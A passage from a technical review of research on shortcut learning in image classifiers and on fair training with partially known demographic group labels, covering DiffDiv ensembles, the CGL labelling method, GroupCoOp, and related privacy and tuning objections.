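where $\tilde K$ is an approximate complexity and $a>0$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. This is an upper bound. It makes every complex function rare, but it doesn't make every simple function common. The basin sizes don't fully support the step either, since they put shape before scale, the reverse of the complexity order. Either basin size is a bad measure of abundance, or abundance doesn't follow complexity as closely as the argument needs.

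The third step draws a conclusion about trained weights from random ones, but gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random. A network might rely on colour because it learns colour in the first few updates, after which the loss is so low that little training signal remains for learning anything else. That would produce the same ranking even if volume played no role.

The argument applies to faces only by analogy. Scimeca and colleagues estimated complexity only for the four DSprites cues, so nobody has shown that ethnicity is simpler than gender or age by that measure.

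### Availability, a broader explanation

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In a diagonal dataset all cues are equally predictive, so only availability can explain why a network prefers one cue over another. A cue's availability may depend on its size as well as its complexity.

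To test size, they drew images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each object carrying one cue. Reading the circle's colour is no more complex than reading the square's, yet a ResNet18 relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger. When the circle was sufficiently larger than the square, this happened even if its colour was the less reliable cue.

Complexity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The size of a cue could also explain the face ranking, since skin covers most of a cropped face, and WCST-ML can't distinguish between the two explanations.

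Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a wide two-layer network, using several approximations. Let $a_i$ be the availability of cue $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be a number that grows with its predictivity. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1>a_2\mu_2.$$

$\mu$ is about 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and about 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. By this formula, the bias favors the less reliable cue once that cue is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its strength. A linear network has no corresponding bias. This matches their experiments on synthetic data, in which linear models were relatively unbiased, a single hidden layer of nonlinear units introduced a bias, and further layers increased it.

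Developers can also change a cue's availability. On Waterbirds, a ResNet18 used the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Removing patches or colour from the background improved accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background.

### Does the architecture matter?

Because their three networks had similar cue preferences, Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the common factor "depends solely on the nature of the cues, rather than the architectures", but later work makes this claim look too strong.

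Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, trained small networks on textured digits, then tested them on digits with the texture of another class. When texture had predicted the label perfectly in early training, a small convolutional network classified 3.2% of these test digits correctly and a small attention-based network 48.0%. But on a simpler task with four shapes, ordinary training left both kinds of network almost wholly dependent on texture, with accuracies of 5.6% and 3.8%.

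In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) found the opposite ranking of architectures. They added a small white patch whose position revealed the class, then tested on images without it. Vision Transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. Higher learning rates made every network rely more on the patch. In a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) report that transformers without information about patch positions ignored the real image content almost entirely.

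Some apparent differences between architectures come from how people train them. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, shuffled small patches of each image to destroy local shape, and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept. A ResNet50 kept 28% with basic training and 62% with a modern training recipe, close to the 64% of a Vision Transformer. Training doesn't explain every difference, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%, and Burgert and colleagues don't determine how much training and architecture each contribute. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) compares networks only within families because its transformers had extra data augmentation.

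In the cleanest test, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, changed only the activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input. Each training image showed a handwritten digit next to a photograph, and both predicted the label, so this was a diagonal dataset with two cues. With ReLU, the network used only the digit and did no better than chance on the photographs. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, it relied on them more.

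This supports the idea that architecture makes simple functions abundant, but it also means that their abundance isn't fixed. The networks that Scimeca and colleagues compared all use ReLU or something close to it, so their agreement is less surprising than it looks. Training matters too, because even with the new activation functions, the network came to rely mainly on the simple cue if it was trained long enough.

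### Making networks disagree

If every random initialisation leads to the same cue, training a hundred networks won't produce one that uses a different cue, such as shape. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein, Oh and colleagues, 2023) introduces DiffDiv, a method that trains networks to differ from one another. Unlike ReBias, DiffDiv doesn't require the developer to know the shortcut in advance.

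A network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape give the same answer on a diagonal image but different answers on the small blue triangle. Rewarding networks for disagreeing on such mixed images therefore encourages them to use different cues, and the images don't need labels.

DiffDiv gets the mixed images from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into images step by step. The researchers trained it only on diagonal data, yet it produced new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in training. The useful stage is between early training, when the generator produces many new combinations but poor images, and late training, when it mostly reproduces the combinations it was given.

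The researchers then trained 100 ResNet18s together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on the diagonal data. The second falls as the networks disagree more on 3,000 generated images, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The team tried five measures of disagreement. One of them is the average distance between each network's output $f_i$ and the mean output $\bar f$ of all $N$ networks, with a minus sign so that training increases it:

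$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_i-\bar f\rVert_1.$$

Without the disagreement term, all 100 networks used colour on DSprites and ethnicity on UTKFace. On CelebA, where the two cues were pale skin and an oval face, all 100 used pale skin. The table gives the largest share of networks that switched to another cue under any of the five measures. The last two columns give average accuracy on diagonal data, first without the disagreement term and then with the measure that produced the most switches on generated images.

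| Dataset and shortcut | Switched, generated images | Switched, real mixed images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSprites, colour | 11% | 16% | 100% | 79% |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 23% | 38% | 92% | 82% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 9% | 14% | 86% | 65% |

The method produces some networks that the ordinary procedure never does, but most still use the shortcut, and accuracy drops sharply. On CelebA, where guessing gives 50%, nine networks in a hundred moved away from the shortcut, and accuracy fell by 21 points. Discarding weak networks afterwards recovers part of the lost accuracy.

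Even the count of switches overstates the change. A network is counted as using the cue on which it scores highest, so one damaged by the disagreement term can be counted as having switched because of a small difference in scores. Average accuracy on the cues other than the shortcut rose by 0.5 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the measure.

The paper presents generated images as a replacement for real mixed ones, which are expensive to collect. But the researchers chose $\gamma$ with the help of real mixed images, so the experiments don't show how well the method works for a developer who has none. Disagreement also doesn't identify which of the hundred networks uses shape. A developer who wants that network needs either some labelled images with mixed cues or a person to inspect what the networks do.

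## Fair training when few group labels are known

Sangwon Jung, Sanghyuk Chun and Taesup Moon wrote *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (2022) without Oh. The paper drops the assumption in Bahng and colleagues' hiring example that the developer has a record of everyone's demographic group, such as gender. Jung and colleagues point out that image collections often lack these group labels. Adding them takes paid human work, and privacy law protects much of the information. The paper therefore studies the case where every image has a task label but only some have a group label.

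### Equal opportunity and its gaps

The paper measures fairness by equal opportunity. A classifier satisfies it if, among people with the same true label, it is equally accurate for every group. With $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for the group, this means that

$$P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a,Y=y)=P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a',Y=y)$$

for every label $y$ and every pair of groups $a$ and $a'$. The gap for a label, $\Delta_y$, is the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups with that label. Jung and colleagues report the worst gap over all labels and the average gap:

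$$\Delta_M=\max_y \Delta_y,\qquad \Delta_A=\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_y\Delta_y.$$

Suppose a classifier of hair colour has these accuracies:

| True hair colour | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Not blond | 94% | 98% | 4 points |

The worst gap is 20 points and the average gap is 12.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell, here 70%. A classifier that was right 60% of the time in all four cells would have no gap but a lower worst-group accuracy. A classifier that called everyone blond would also have no gap, so a small gap means little unless accuracy is reported too.

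Cross-bias generalisation concerns what happens when the data change. In a population with more blond men, the classifier above would become less accurate, because it misclassifies blond men most often. Closing the gaps would prevent this if the images within each cell stayed similar. It would not protect against a shortcut unrelated to gender, such as studio lighting.

### Guessing groups, but only when confident

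Most fair-training methods compare groups during training, so they need everyone's group label. The paper's solution, Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL), fills in the missing ones:

1. Split the people with known groups, using 80% for training and 20% for validation.
2. Train a group classifier on the training part.
3. On the validation part, choose a confidence threshold $\tau$. The best threshold is the one that maximises the number of correct guesses above it plus the number of wrong guesses below it.
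4. For each person without a group label, keep the classifier's guess if its confidence exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise, draw a group at random, using the group frequencies among labelled people with the same task label.
5. Run any fair-training method on the completed data.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.80, and 90% of the blond people with known groups are women. Two blond people have no group label. The classifier predicts with confidence 0.95 that the first is a man, so CGL labels that person a man. It predicts with confidence 0.60 that the second is a man. Because this is below $\tau$, CGL discards the prediction and draws the label at random, choosing woman with probability 0.9 and man with probability 0.1.

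The second record will probably contradict the guess, but it doesn't need to be right. The draw keeps the person's hair colour in the training data and stops a doubtful guess from distorting the comparison between groups.

Two propositions support this design. Let $q$ be the true probability that a person with image $x$ and label $y$ belongs to group 1, and let $\pi$ be the share of group 1 among everyone with that label. Bayes' rule gives the contribution of the image to the difference between the groups:

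$$\Delta(x,y)=P(x\mid y)\left(\frac{q}{\pi}-\frac{1-q}{1-\pi}\right).$$

Drawing the group at random replaces $q$ with $\pi$, which makes the bracket zero. This gives the second proposition, that people with randomly drawn groups contribute nothing to the measured gap. It holds for probabilities, but actual draws add some noise. Fair-training methods also minimise substitutes for the gap rather than the gap itself.

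The first proposition compares random draws with keeping every guess, which amounts to rounding $q$ to 0 or 1. If the groups are equally common, the bracket takes these values:

| Confidence in group 1 | True value | Guess kept | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.8 | 2 | 0 |

The random draw is closer to the truth for the person whose group is in doubt, and the guess is closer for the other person. The two are equally close at 0.75.

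The proof assumes two groups and a group classifier that outputs the true probabilities. It also covers each image's contribution separately. Errors with opposite signs can cancel when the contributions are added, so smaller individual errors don't guarantee a better estimate of the total gap.

The algorithm differs from the proposition in another way. When an ideal classifier makes a guess with 0.60 confidence, the guess is right 60% of the time, so step 3 would keep it. With two groups, every guess has a confidence of at least 0.50, so step 3 would keep them all and CGL would be the same as plain guessing. In practice, networks are often overconfident, so CGL still has some bad guesses to remove. The proposition therefore explains less of the method's success than it appears to.

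### Large gains on one dataset, mixed results elsewhere

Jung and colleagues mainly combined CGL with three fair-training methods. MFD penalises differences between groups in the network's internal features. FairHSIC makes those features less dependent on the group, using the same dependence measure as ReBias. LBC reweights the training examples. For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the smallest worst gap among those that kept at least 95% of ordinary training's accuracy, or 90% on COMPAS.

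Jung and colleagues predicted age from UTKFace photographs, with four ethnic groups, and blond hair from CelebA photographs, with two genders. They also predicted reoffending from COMPAS records of about 5,000 defendants, with two ethnic groups. The table shows their results for MFD when 10% of people have a group label. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the worst gap in percentage points.

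| Treatment of the other 90% | UTKFace | CelebA | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 73.88 / 36.00 | 88.96 / 5.83 | 59.95 / 7.15 |
| All groups random | 82.04 / 37.25 | 87.71 / 26.67 | 64.87 / 18.39 |
| All groups guessed | 79.17 / 35.75 | 90.69 / 10.28 | 64.32 / 15.55 |
| CGL | 82.15 / 27.25 | 90.90 / 7.22 | 63.61 / 13.57 |
| True groups supplied | 81.15 / 24.00 | 90.14 / 8.33 | 62.30 / 7.18 |

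On UTKFace, CGL reduces the worst gap by 8.75 points compared with training only on people with group labels. The paper reports an accuracy gain of 8.23 points, though its table implies 8.27. Almost all of that gain comes from training on everyone, since assigning groups at random gives nearly the same accuracy. CGL's own contribution is the smaller gap, which is 8.5 points below the gap with plain guessing.

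It achieves this even though its group labels are less accurate than plain guesses (75.2% against 77.7%). The kind of error seems to matter more than the number of errors. In a simulation where the group classifier's mistakes were random instead of systematic, the gap also fell well below that of plain guessing.

On the other two datasets, CelebA and COMPAS, leaving out the unlabelled people gives a smaller gap than CGL. CelebA has about 200,000 images, so 10% is still a lot of labelled data. With only 1% labelled, CGL does better on both measures, with 90.14% accuracy and a gap of 10.83 points, against 82.50% and 15.56 points when unlabelled people are left out. On COMPAS, leaving people out lowers accuracy, which may explain part of the small gap. But CGL's gap there is still almost twice the gap with true group labels.

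CGL's advantage over plain guessing also depends on the fair-training method. With FairHSIC, CGL's worst gap on UTKFace at 10% labelled is only one point smaller than that of plain guessing, and on CelebA plain guessing has the smaller gap at three of the four label shares, including 13.61 against 17.22 points at 10%. With LBC, the CelebA result reverses, with gaps of 26.11 points for plain guessing and 17.50 for CGL. Each of these CelebA figures is an average of only two runs. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, CGL mostly has the smallest gap, but with LBC all the plotted gaps are within about one point of each other.

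Jung and colleagues also say that fair training on a small labelled subset can be less fair than ordinary training. On UTKFace, this holds for two of three methods. The worst gap is 39.00 points for ordinary training, compared with 42.00 for FairHSIC and 42.50 for LBC with 10% of the data labelled. The third method, MFD, has a smaller gap than ordinary training.

The last experiment adds 73,377 faces without group labels from FairFace, a collection balanced by ethnicity, to the fully labelled UTKFace training set.

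| Training | Accuracy | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, UTKFace | 80.29% | 39.00 |
| MFD, UTKFace | 83.46% | 25.00 |
| Ordinary, both sets | 81.15% | 24.00 |
| MFD with CGL, both sets | 84.38% | 19.50 |

Training on more data without a fairness method reduced the gap slightly more than MFD did on the original data. Adding CGL and MFD reduced it by another 4.5 points. Developers who can get more varied photographs may be better off collecting them first.

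### Objections to guessing

CGL's random draw may be a weakness. Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji (2023), in *Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime*, criticise a similar method because its draws inherit any noise in the observed group frequencies. Their own method applies the fairness constraint only to people whose group it can predict with low uncertainty. They find that including uncertain people can worsen the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which supports CGL's decision to ignore doubtful guesses, though not its use of a random draw to replace them.

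The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that methods of this kind need enough people with group labels to train the group classifier. CGL's results on CelebA with group labels for 1% of the data are encouraging, but 1% of a large dataset can still be many people.

The privacy objection is more serious. A person may have no group label because they refused to give one, and CGL guesses what they withheld. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) argues that the harm depends on the attribute, because guessing gender from a photograph can misgender someone, while guesses about race or age can be inaccurate and harmful in other ways. Developers can also guess attributes that most people would not expect an image to reveal. For example, *FairLLaVA* (2026) proposes filling in missing group labels from chest X-rays. Its predictor of sex scores 0.95 and 0.98 on two datasets,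 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) reports that fair training, even with genuine group labels, makes models more vulnerable to attacks that infer a person's attributes or whether their data was in the training set. The proposed attack compares the predictions of a biased model with those of a fair one, so an attacker needs access to both.

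*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 2026, allows providers and deployers of AI systems to process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep the protected data secure and away from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

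Another objection is that the measured differences may come from tuning. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared seven fair-training methods on tabular data, including Adult and COMPAS, while varying the batch size, learning rate, network architecture and strength of each method. No method was consistently best, and when they compared only each method's best runs, several were competitive on almost every dataset. HSIC, the best method in an earlier benchmark with fixed settings, did less well with small batches on two small datasets, which fits the trouble ReBias had with them.

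Ganesh and colleagues did not test CGL or missing group labels, so their result doesn't refute CGL. But Jung and colleagues searched mainly over the strength of each fairness method and kept the other training settings fixed. More tuning could easily erase a one-point advantage over plain guessing, though it is less likely to erase the 8.5-point advantage on UTKFace. The COMPAS results deserve particular caution because Ganesh and colleagues found that, for 93% of the people in that dataset, the prediction depended on which of several similarly accurate ordinary models made it.

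### GroupCoOp: the same idea applied to shortcuts

Oh co-wrote a later paper, *GroupCoOp* (Kim, Oh and Kwak, 2025), that uses CGL's labelling idea. It adapts CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, without changing CLIP's existing weights. Each group combines a class with an unwanted cue, such as waterbirds on land, and the goal is high worst-group accuracy rather than equal opportunity.

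GroupCoOp learns a short text prompt for each group, made of four trainable word vectors followed by the class name. To classify an image, it finds the nearest prompt and returns that prompt's class. A waterbird on land can therefore match the prompt for its group instead of having to resemble waterbirds on water. Training batches contain equal numbers from each group, so common groups don't outweigh rare ones.

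This requires group labels for the training images. Kim and colleagues train a small classifier of the unwanted cue on a validation set that has these labels, then choose a confidence threshold as in CGL. For uncertain images, they draw the cue label at random without using its validation-set frequencies, which may not match those in the training set. They describe the method as needing no group annotation, but the validation set still needs it.

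With the ResNet50 version of CLIP, GroupCoOp reaches a worst-group accuracy of 84.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 65.0% for prompts learned per class and 82.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On CelebA, GroupCoOp reaches 90.3%, compared with 43.5% for class prompts and 89.9% for the best earlier method. True group labels would raise GroupCoOp's scores only to 86.1% and 90.4%, so guessing the labels reduces accuracy very little here. On Nonliving26, whose training data are balanced between groups, GroupCoOp only ties with class prompts at 67.3%. Although GroupCoOp improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, it lowers in-distribution accuracy from 96.1% with class prompts to 86.7%.

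Most of the improvement seems to come from the group labels, not the prompts. On Waterbirds, an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features has a worst-group accuracy of 61.2%. Balancing the groups raises it to 81.3%, and predicting groups instead of classes raises it to 84.7%. Replacing the linear classifier with learned prompts adds only 0.2 points. The prompts help more when data are scarce. With 5% of the training images and true group labels, they reach 67.7%, compared with 64.2% for the linear version.
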